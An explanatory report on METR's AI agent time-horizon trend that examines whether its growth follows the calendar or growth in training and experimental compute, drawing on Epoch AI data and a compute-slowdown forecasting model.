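# How far forecasts of AI agent time horizons depend on continued growth in compute and investment

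## What a time horizon measures and what goes into raising it

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent here is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, read the results and continue without help. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and plots it against the release dates of leading models. Time horizons have risen exponentially on this plot, and forecasters extend the trend to estimate when agents will handle projects of weeks or months.

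Over the same years, AI companies exponentially increased the computing power behind their models and the money they spent on it. It is an open question whether time horizons would keep growing at the same rate if compute and investment grew more slowly. Answering it requires knowing how METR measures time horizons and what the companies put into their models.

### How METR arrives at a horizon

To measure a time horizon, researchers first time people on a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours; writing a script that converts data files from one format to another takes a person about 56 minutes. The other seven are machine-learning research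 problems, each assigned a fixed length of eight hours. METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

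Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and every run counts as a success or a failure. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in human time. The fit gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which p is 0.8, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). A larger β makes the curve steeper and brings the two horizons closer together. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones; a ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's original figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025)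 noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's reliability can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is based on the time needed by a competent person who has never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code.

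Equal ratios of human time also don't always correspond to equal increases in difficulty for an AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that flat range in 2023 and the leading models of early 2025 were above it, so some of the growth measured in between probably required little improvement in ability.

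### The trend, as METR has measured it

METR uses release dates only in the second step, when it fits a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves. The exponential trend is an empirical finding, and the method would also allow training compute on the horizontal axis instead.

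Kwa and colleagues made the first estimate in March 2025. They found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240) for models from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, which had one of 110 minutes. The 80% horizon was shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. Part of that drop came from the new tasks, which cut the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. These revisions make the trend steeper even without any new models. METR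 wrote that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

METR published its latest estimate on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The doubling time is about 3.6 months across the TH1.1 tasks and a newer set, TH2. Faisal (2026) reports this figure in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. It equals roughly 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024, so it is no evidence of a further speed-up within 2026. Progress is still nearly twice as fast as the original pace, and researchers disagree about what caused the acceleration around 2024.

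These slopes seem more reliable than the horizons they connect, because many of the likely errors would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The test could not detect whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the slope wrong.

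### Where the frontier stands

Time horizon measurements are poor at the top of the range. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 320 minutes at 50%, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. A few weeks later, the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of those are guesses, and that Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

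The TH2 tasks are meant to fix this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes them as far longer than the old ones and in part more open-ended. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks on the enlarged suite that take a person about a work week. This figure is rounded, secondhand and given without an uncertainty interval, so it supports little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

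The 80% horizon is less clear. If the 50% horizon is still four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the frontier 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. Naam converted this figure from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rather than taking it from METR's runs. Either the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has narrowed considerably, or the 40-hour or 26.7-hour figure is well off.

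Naam's larger complaint is that METR's tasks differ from real work. He compares his 26.7 hours with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their models' performance on real work inside the companies, and finds it 133 and 177 times too high, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, unlike much real work. METR acknowledges this, and its November evaluation included a test in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful.

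A gap in level alone would matter little for a question about growth, but Naam argues that the slope differs too, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. Kwa and colleagues, however, split their tasks by messiness and found similar trends in both halves, although models performed worse on the messier tasks. Four months of data from one company are not enough to overturn that finding. But the finding rests on tasks from early 2025, so it doesn't settle how today's models progress on work that no program can score. From here on, this report discusses the trend on tasks like METR's.

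Cotra doubts that time horizons remain meaningful beyond a few weeks, because most month-long projects break down into shorter pieces that different workers can do in parallel. An agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size.

### From doubling times to growth rates

Doubling times are easy to picture, but log growth rates are easier to calculate with. If a horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. The natural logarithm of that factor, 12 × 0.693 / T, is the log growth rate per year. A doubling time of 7 months gives a yearly factor of 3.3 and a log growth rate of 1.19, while a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a factor of 10 and a rate of 2.31.

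| Estimate | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Log growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 | 1.22 |
| METR, TH1.1, January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 1.29 |
| METR, TH1.1, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 1.93 |
| METR, TH1.1, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 2.84 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 | 2.31 |

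Going from a time horizon of one work week (40 hours) to one work month, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours, is a 4.2-fold increase. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.43. Dividing it by the growth rate gives 1.2 years at the old pace, or a little over seven months at the new one.

Log growth rates are also convenient because when one quantity is the product of two others, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. The accounting of inputs relies on this.

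### What goes in

The most familiar input is training compute, the total computation used to train one model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. In the first and longest-established phase of training, a model learns to predict text. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Reinforcement learning compute is the share of training compute used in this phase. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's tasks are largely of this kind.

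Before a company trains the model it will release, its researchers test ideas on smaller runs, many of which fail. The compute used for these runs is called experimental compute. Research compute consists of experimental compute and training compute, and excludes the chips that serve paying users.

Another input, the inference budget, matters only once the model is finished. It is the amount an agent may use on one attempt at a task, measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), money or computation. METR limits tokens and time for every run, so each published horizon is for a model working under a particular budget, and a larger budget can raise the score.

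Raising time horizons also takes research labor, which comes from people who think of better methods and, increasingly, from the AI systems that help them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labor, which adds to total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. A shortage of chips may limit how much the extra labor adds to research effort, because new ideas still have to be tested. Davidson thinks recent evidence rules out the strongest versions of this bottleneck but considers a later one plausible.

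Companies pay for all of this with capital, most of which goes into capital expenditure, or capex, meaning long-lived assets such as chips, data centers and power supply. They commit this money years ahead, expecting revenue that may not arrive, so a change in investor sentiment can affect the supply of compute long after it happens.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic progress accumulated since some base year. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the log growth rates, 1.39 and 1.10, add up to 2.48. This calculation treats the two factors as separate, but they may not be. Experiments to find better methods use compute, and Davidson points out that some algorithms may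 emerge only at larger scale. If so, methods would improve more slowly once training runs stopped growing.

A horizon forecast depends on inputs if its dates would change when the inputs took a different path. A straight line through past horizons cannot show this, because compute also grew exponentially over the period, and the line would look much the same whether compute or something else that rose steadily drove the horizon. These explanations can be told apart only when growth in compute changes. The elasticity of horizon to compute measures how strong the dependence is. It is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute, with methods held fixed. If it were zero, a compute slowdown (slower growth, with the total still rising) would not change the forecast, as long as methods kept improving at the same rate. If it were one, and yearly growth in training compute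 fell from fourfold to twofold with nothing else changing, the horizon's log growth rate would drop by 0.69, from 2.31 to 1.62 per year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to just over five.

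## Whether the trend follows the calendar or the inputs

METR's trend line relates the logarithm of the frontier time horizon to the release date. Read as a statement about what drives progress, it is the calendar hypothesis:

ln h = a + g·d

Here h is the horizon, d is the date in years, g is the log growth rate and a is a constant. The date stands for whatever accumulates year after year without depending on compute, such as researchers' experience. Under this hypothesis, the horizon would keep growing at rate g however compute changed.

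The input hypothesis replaces the date with training compute, C:

ln h = b + E·ln C

E is the elasticity of horizon with respect to compute, and b is another constant. Research compute or money could replace C. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relies on a hypothesis of this kind, with horizon growth proportional to compute growth.

### Two equations, one line

Suppose compute grows at a steady log rate k, so that ln C = c + k·d. Putting this into the input equation gives:

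ln h = (b + E·c) + (E·k)·d

This is the calendar equation with g equal to E·k. Both hypotheses predict the same line, so no measure of fit can favor one of them. A regression on date and compute together can't separate them either, because the data determine only the sum m + E·k, where m is the part of the growth rate due to the calendar. At METR's original pace that sum is 1.22 per year, and compute growth of 4.4-fold a year makes k 1.48. The data are fit equally well by an elasticity E of 0.82 with no calendar effect, an elasticity of zero with a calendar effect of 1.22, or an even split with E at 0.41 and m at 0.61.

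The three versions give different forecasts as soon as compute leaves its trend. If k fell by half, so that compute grew about 2.1-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time would rise from just under 7 months to about 14 in the first version, stay the same in the second, and rise to 9 months in the third.

Compute has grown so steadily that it is hard to tell whether the trend in time horizons follows it or the calendar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates from 428 models that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4- to 4.7-fold a year since 2010. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to May 2024, found four- to fivefold yearly growth both for notable models and for the ten largest at any time. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3, released in May 2020, it would have reached 1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 in December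 2023. The largest models of those months, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

Epoch found one clear slowdown in the growth of training compute. Around 2018, growth among the ten largest models slowed to about 4.2-fold a year. A change like this is what we would need to tell whether time horizons follow the calendar or the inputs, but METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, slightly too late to capture it.

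### Moore's law and Wright's law

People who study industrial technology faced this question long before AI forecasters did. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time d (cost = A·e^(−m·d)). Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls as a power of cumulative production x, the total made so far (cost = B·x^(−w)). People usually interpret Wright's law as learning by doing. The difference matters for policy because a government can speed up the fall in solar panel costs by buying more panels under Wright's law, but not under Moore's.

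*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Moore's law and Wright's law on 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It fitted each law to the data before a given year and measured the errors in its forecasts for later years. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's was nearly as accurate, and the errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

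The economist Devendra Sahal had already proposed the explanation derived above. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, Moore's law is equivalent to Wright's law with w = m/r. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponents they measured were close to m/r. They also tried a law that combined time with cumulative production, but dropped it from the comparison because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well. A regression of time horizons on both date and compute, with only a couple of dozen models, is likely to have the same problem.

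Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, separated the effects of production experience from those of time by studying American military production in World War II, when orders depended on the needs of the war and output no longer moved in step with time. They found that production experience and outside technological progress both contributed to lower costs, in roughly similar proportions. Those proportions need not carry over to AI, but the method does. It requires a period in which the input changes for reasons unrelated to progress itself.

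### Freezing compute and doubling it

No such period exists yet for AI, but imagining one makes the hypotheses more precise. Suppose that from tomorrow, AI companies could use only the chips they already own. Under the calendar hypothesis, the horizon would keep doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon depends on training compute alone, it would stop growing once companies were using all their chips for the largest training run they could manage.

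If compute stopped growing, time horizons would keep growing, but more slowly, because researchers would still find better methods and have their existing chips to test them on. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, and lists compute for experiments among the things that algorithmic progress needs. If the same shares apply to horizons, a freeze in compute would at first lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to between 4.5 and 6 months.

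The slowdown might get worse later if methods depend on all the research compute that companies have ever used, much as cost under Wright's law depends on cumulative production. A fixed stock of chips would keep adding to this total, but by the same amount each year. If the total had been growing 4.4-fold a year, its log growth rate would fall to about 40% of its old value after one year and 25% after two. Progress in methods would slow with it but never stop completely.

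Suppose instead that every company's compute doubles overnight. The calendar hypothesis again implies no change. With an elasticity of 0.82, the next generation of models would have a horizon 77% longer than otherwise, a gain equal to nearly six months of progress at the original pace. Growth would then continue at its old rate. Any gain from extra experiments would take longer to arrive, because doubling the number of chips doesn't immediately increase the total research already done.

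A sudden doubling of compute mostly shows how compute directly affects a model when methods are held fixed. A long freeze also shows how much the methods depend on compute, which matters a good deal for forecasts beyond 2030.

### Comparing models of similar age

Even without an actual freeze in inputs, researchers can compare models released at the same time with different amounts of compute, or models with similar compute released at different times. They can also look for breaks in the trend in either time horizons or inputs. AI companies could run the cleanest test by training several sizes of model with the same methods and measuring each one's horizon.

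Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the first kind of comparison on a large scale. They used data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression relates each score to training compute, release period and developer. The period effect measures what all models of that time gained apart from compute, so it represents the calendar. Because developers had different budgets, the data include variation in compute that a single frontier line lacks.

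One study found that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Between its first period, ending in September 2023, and its last, beginning in July 2024, shared algorithmic progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The study concluded that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth slows.

The share for compute is probably too high. It comes from comparing Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the first period studied, with GPT-4.5, and it assumes that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Epoch's estimates for the same two models differ by a factor of only about 260. Llama 2 was also behind the frontier in 2023. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier with about 26 times as much compute, and GPT-4.5 used only ten times as much as GPT-4. Measured from GPT-4, compute and shared algorithmic progress contributed similar factors, 10 and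 7.5. MMLU-Pro, the benchmark used, also doesn't require a model to carry out long tasks with tools, so the result is only indirect evidence about time horizons.

A smaller dataset from Epoch AI pairs METR's original horizon estimates with estimates of training compute. A few of its rows allow the same comparisons directly on horizons.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
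|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 56 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 137 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 42 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 54 |

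OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b within days of each other. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b and has a time horizon 3.3 times as long, which implies an elasticity of horizon with respect to compute of about 0.45. But xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, and its horizon is no longer than GPT-5's. Differences between developers can evidently outweigh the effect of compute.

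Release dates matter more than training compute in these rows. In the 17 months between Qwen2-72B and Kimi K2 Thinking, training compute rose by a factor of 1.4 and the time horizon by a factor of 24, or close to tenfold a year.

Comparing two models from different companies is imprecise, and METR (2026) has cautioned that its error bars have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction, but a 24-fold gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds. A more serious problem is that a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, or copy methods that others worked out on bigger clusters, so part of Kimi's horizon may come from compute that other companies used. These rows show that a given amount of training compute now produces a much longer time horizon than it used to, but not that this would have happened if nobody's compute had been growing.

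### The 2024 acceleration

The change of pace in 2024 is the best natural experiment so far. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best fit put the break between them at April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a speed-up of about 90%. For METR's time horizons, Epoch found a speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024.

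The timing and size of the speed-up are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the break in the index runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anything from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, just after that interval ends. (Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.) The mismatch may come from Epoch's method, which required the two fitted lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would pull the fitted break to an earlier date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided this by allowing jumps. It compared eight curves on four measures of capability. For three of the measures, including METR's horizon, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

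The fourth measure, built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that did speed up lean toward programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers, so they are evidence of acceleration on tasks like METR's but not necessarily on other kinds of tasks.

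A break in the trend is also hard to distinguish from a gradual curve. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of growth to METR's newer data, and all four fit about equally well. Their forecasts differed widely, with exponential growth reaching a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 and a quadratic curve reaching it in late 2029. A kink becomes visible only when he adds the older AI models. The shape of the horizon curve alone gives little evidence about what drives it.

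METR's scale might account for part of the jump. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and the frontier crossed much of that range in 2024, going from 7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April to 39 minutes for o1 in December. METR's straight-line assumption fits worst for GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of them, the corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

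The acceleration looks real despite this objection. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithm of METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's figures therefore behave more like a measure of ability than of minutes, so a bend in them can't come only from the flat range. The fast pace also continued above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with human time. METR's original estimates rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 eleven months later, a doubling time of just under four months. The flat range is still a good reason not to read much into the difference between a 7-minute model and a 30-minute one.

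According to an argument from early 2026, a speedup in the growth of time horizons was evidence that horizons depend less on compute than people had believed. For years, horizons and compute had both grown three- to fourfold a year. Then horizons began growing about tenfold a year, while companies' spending on compute grew no faster than before. After two years at the new pace, horizons would be about ten times as long as the old trend predicted, even though compute had stayed on its earlier trend.

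Epoch's list of training runs mostly supports this. The training compute of the largest known model grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 4.3-fold a year from Gemini Ultra in December 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025. For 14 months after Gemini Ultra, the list contains no model trained on more compute, and the time horizons METR measured rose more than fourfold in that period. GPT-5 has about 25 times the horizon of GPT-4 on roughly three times the training compute.

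If the elasticity of time horizons to training compute had stayed at 0.82, the 40% speed-up that Epoch found would have required training compute to grow about eightfold a year. METR's latest pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, would require about 17-fold growth. No growth rate in Epoch's compute series is close to either figure. So neither training compute with a constant elasticity nor a constant growth rate over time can explain the change of pace in 2024.

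Looser forms of the input hypothesis remain plausible because Epoch AI's series covers only training compute, and only for models whose compute outsiders can estimate. It has no figure for o1 or o3, the reasoning models at the center of the episode. It also excludes experimental compute, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their total compute faster than the world as a whole. In 2024, companies also began to use far more compute per answer and to scale up reinforcement learning from a small base. Several inputs changed within the same few months, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

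The larger limitation is that this experiment did not include a compute slowdown. In 2024, methods changed while the largest training runs kept growing about fourfold a year. The episode is good evidence that new methods can speed up horizon growth without faster growth in training compute, but much weaker evidence that companies would have found those methods, or could have kept improving them so quickly, if compute had stopped growing.

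## The argument that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth

The 2024 acceleration does not show whether companies would have found new methods as quickly if their compute had stopped growing. A November 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill of MIT, independent researcher Ben Snodin and METR's Joel Becker, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, implies that they would not have. It argues that better methods come from experiments, which need chips to run. Compute therefore raises time horizons by allowing both larger training runs and more research. The paper concludes that if the growth rate of research compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

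### The two equations

The first equation relates the horizon to what goes into a model:

Y = F(A·C)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes, C is training compute in FLOP, and A is the algorithmic progress accumulated so far. The product A·C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon, and at this stage of the argument it can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how methods improve. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on how research drives growth:

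dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and E is experimental compute (not the elasticity, as in the previous section). The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of progress. If it is less than 1, progress less than doubles, perhaps because some experiments duplicate others. The exponent β determines how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and has nothing to do with the β in METR's success curve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods:

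growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise this growth rate, and past progress lowers it because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The equation has no term for the researchers.

### From the equations to the result

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and differentiating it with respect to time gives:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

All growth rates here are log growth rates per year. The symbol γ denotes the elasticity of horizon to compute with methods held fixed. Because F depends only on the product of A and C, making methods 1% more efficient has the same effect as using 1% more compute.

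To replace the growth of A with something measurable, Whitfill and colleagues used the steady state of the second equation. Methods improve at a steady rate only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If methods improve faster than that, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. If they improve more slowly, progress speeds up. Either way, the growth rate approaches:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

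Steady progress in methods therefore requires experimental compute to keep growing exponentially.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the rate of progress in methods approaches its steady state with a half-life of months. If λ is 1, half of any gap closes in about six months when experimental compute grows fourfold a year, and in about a year when it grows twofold. A compute slowdown would therefore take a year or more to have its full effect on progress in methods. Their formula leaves out this delay and the time a company needs to train and release a model on new chips.

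The last step is to assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

If γ, λ and β don't change, horizon growth is a fixed multiple of compute growth. Forecasters can estimate this multiple by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth, without knowing the three constants separately. The elasticity of 0.82 in the previous section is one such multiple. It is larger than γ because it includes the effect of compute on methods.

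### A slowdown from fourfold to twofold growth

Suppose research compute has been growing fourfold a year and the horizon has been doubling every seven months, its original pace. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models discussed below. With that value, λ/β has to be 0.89 to match the seven-month doubling time. They cite a similar estimate of λ/β for OpenAI, 0.95. Now suppose compute growth falls to twofold a year.

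| Log growth rate per year | Compute grows fourfold | Compute grows twofold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Methods (A) | 1.23 | 0.62 |
| Effective compute (A·C) | 2.62 | 1.31 |
| Horizon (effective compute × 0.454) | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 7 months | 14 months |

It is the log growth rate that halves. The yearly factor for the horizon falls from 3.3 to 1.8.

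If methods had kept improving at their old rate, the doubling time would have lengthened only to nine and a half months. Slightly more than half of the lost growth comes directly from smaller training runs, and the rest from the assumption that methods slow down along with compute.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation rests on four premises:

1. Time horizons and research compute have both grown at constant rates.
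2. Training and experiments take fixed shares of research compute.
3. Compute is the only research input that determines how fast methods improve.
4. F is a power law, meaning that Y is proportional to (A·C)^γ with the same γ at every scale.

### Constant growth in the past

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first premise using OpenAI, the company with the most data on both quantities. They estimated its research compute from 2018 to 2025 from its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's figures on its spending. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. On a logarithmic scale, compute and horizons both followed nearly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

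When Whitfill and colleagues published, the evidence for a constant rate of horizon growth was good. METR had found that an exponential curve fit much better than a linear or hyperbolic one for models released up to March 2025. Two months later, METR (2026) reported a shorter doubling time for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. That doesn't overlap with the interval of 162 to 223 days for the original estimate, which covered the whole period since 2019. The comparison is imperfect because METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks and had to use old estimates for everything before 2023.

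The data up to early 2026 did not settle whether the growth rate had changed. The data science student Korenblit refitted METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times, and found that the trend bends in early 2024 and is more than seven times as steep afterward. But a straight line fit almost as well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. This makes a single constant rate much harder to defend, because the faster pace has now lasted more than two years.

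Faster horizon growth would be no problem for the argument if compute growth had sped up to match, but the known training runs show no such change. One way to see how much is left to explain is to solve the growth equation for methods:

growth of A = (growth of Y / γ) − growth of C

Whitfill and colleagues used METR's horizons up to 2025 and Epoch AI's compute estimates to estimate that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Their central estimate agrees with earlier work based on other data. If horizons double every 3.6 months and compute grows fourfold a year, the same formula gives an improvement in methods of about 40-fold a year. Either methods have improved very fast since 2024, or a given increase in effective compute now lengthens horizons more than it used to.

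Recent figures from Anthropic also suggest that horizons have grown more than training compute alone would explain. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) noted that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models may have used more, but that the figure probably applies to Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If so, Opus 4.6 used at most about five times as much training compute as GPT-4. With an elasticity of 0.454, that increase would only double the horizon, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, is some 200 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes.

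The premise of constant growth therefore holds reasonably well up to 2024 and fails afterward, at least for horizons. Forecasters can still assume that horizon growth will be proportional to compute growth from now on, but they have to choose the multiple. With compute growing fourfold a year, the multiple is 0.86 at the original pace of horizon growth and 1.67 at the latest pace. If compute growth then fell to twofold a year, the horizon doubling time would rise to 14 months with the lower multiple and to about 7 months with the higher one.

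The multiple has already doubled once without a matching change in compute growth, so it could change again. It might fall if the recent gains came from a source that companies can exploit only once. Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models as agents may have been such a source in 2024 and 2025. They also expected limits on compute to slow horizon growth only "somewhat", because companies would respond by investing more in algorithms.

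### A fixed split between training and experiments

The formula needs training and experimental compute to grow at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues worked out what happens if they don't. The sum in the growth equation then gains an extra term:

(s_E − (λ/β)·s_C) × (growth of C − growth of E)

Here s_E is the share of research compute that goes to experiments, and s_C is the share that goes to training. The term disappears if the two kinds of compute grow equally fast, or if s_E equals (λ/β)·s_C. Whitfill and colleagues called both conditions plausible.

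The second condition looks implausible given their own figures. Elsewhere in the note, they assume that training uses a tenth of research compute, based on Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. With λ/β at 0.89, the two sides of the condition are 0.9 and 0.09. The formula is therefore accurate only while training and experiments grow at similar rates.

In a slowdown, companies would have a reason to let those rates diverge. Suppose research compute starts to grow only twofold a year, but a company keeps expanding its training runs fourfold. Training's share of research compute would rise from 10% to 20% after one year and 40% after two. Experimental compute would still grow, by a factor of 1.8 in the first year and 1.5 in the second. The horizon would double about every 10 months during those two years, instead of every 14 months as strict proportionality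 implies. In the third year, training would take 80% of research compute, and experimental compute would have to shrink.

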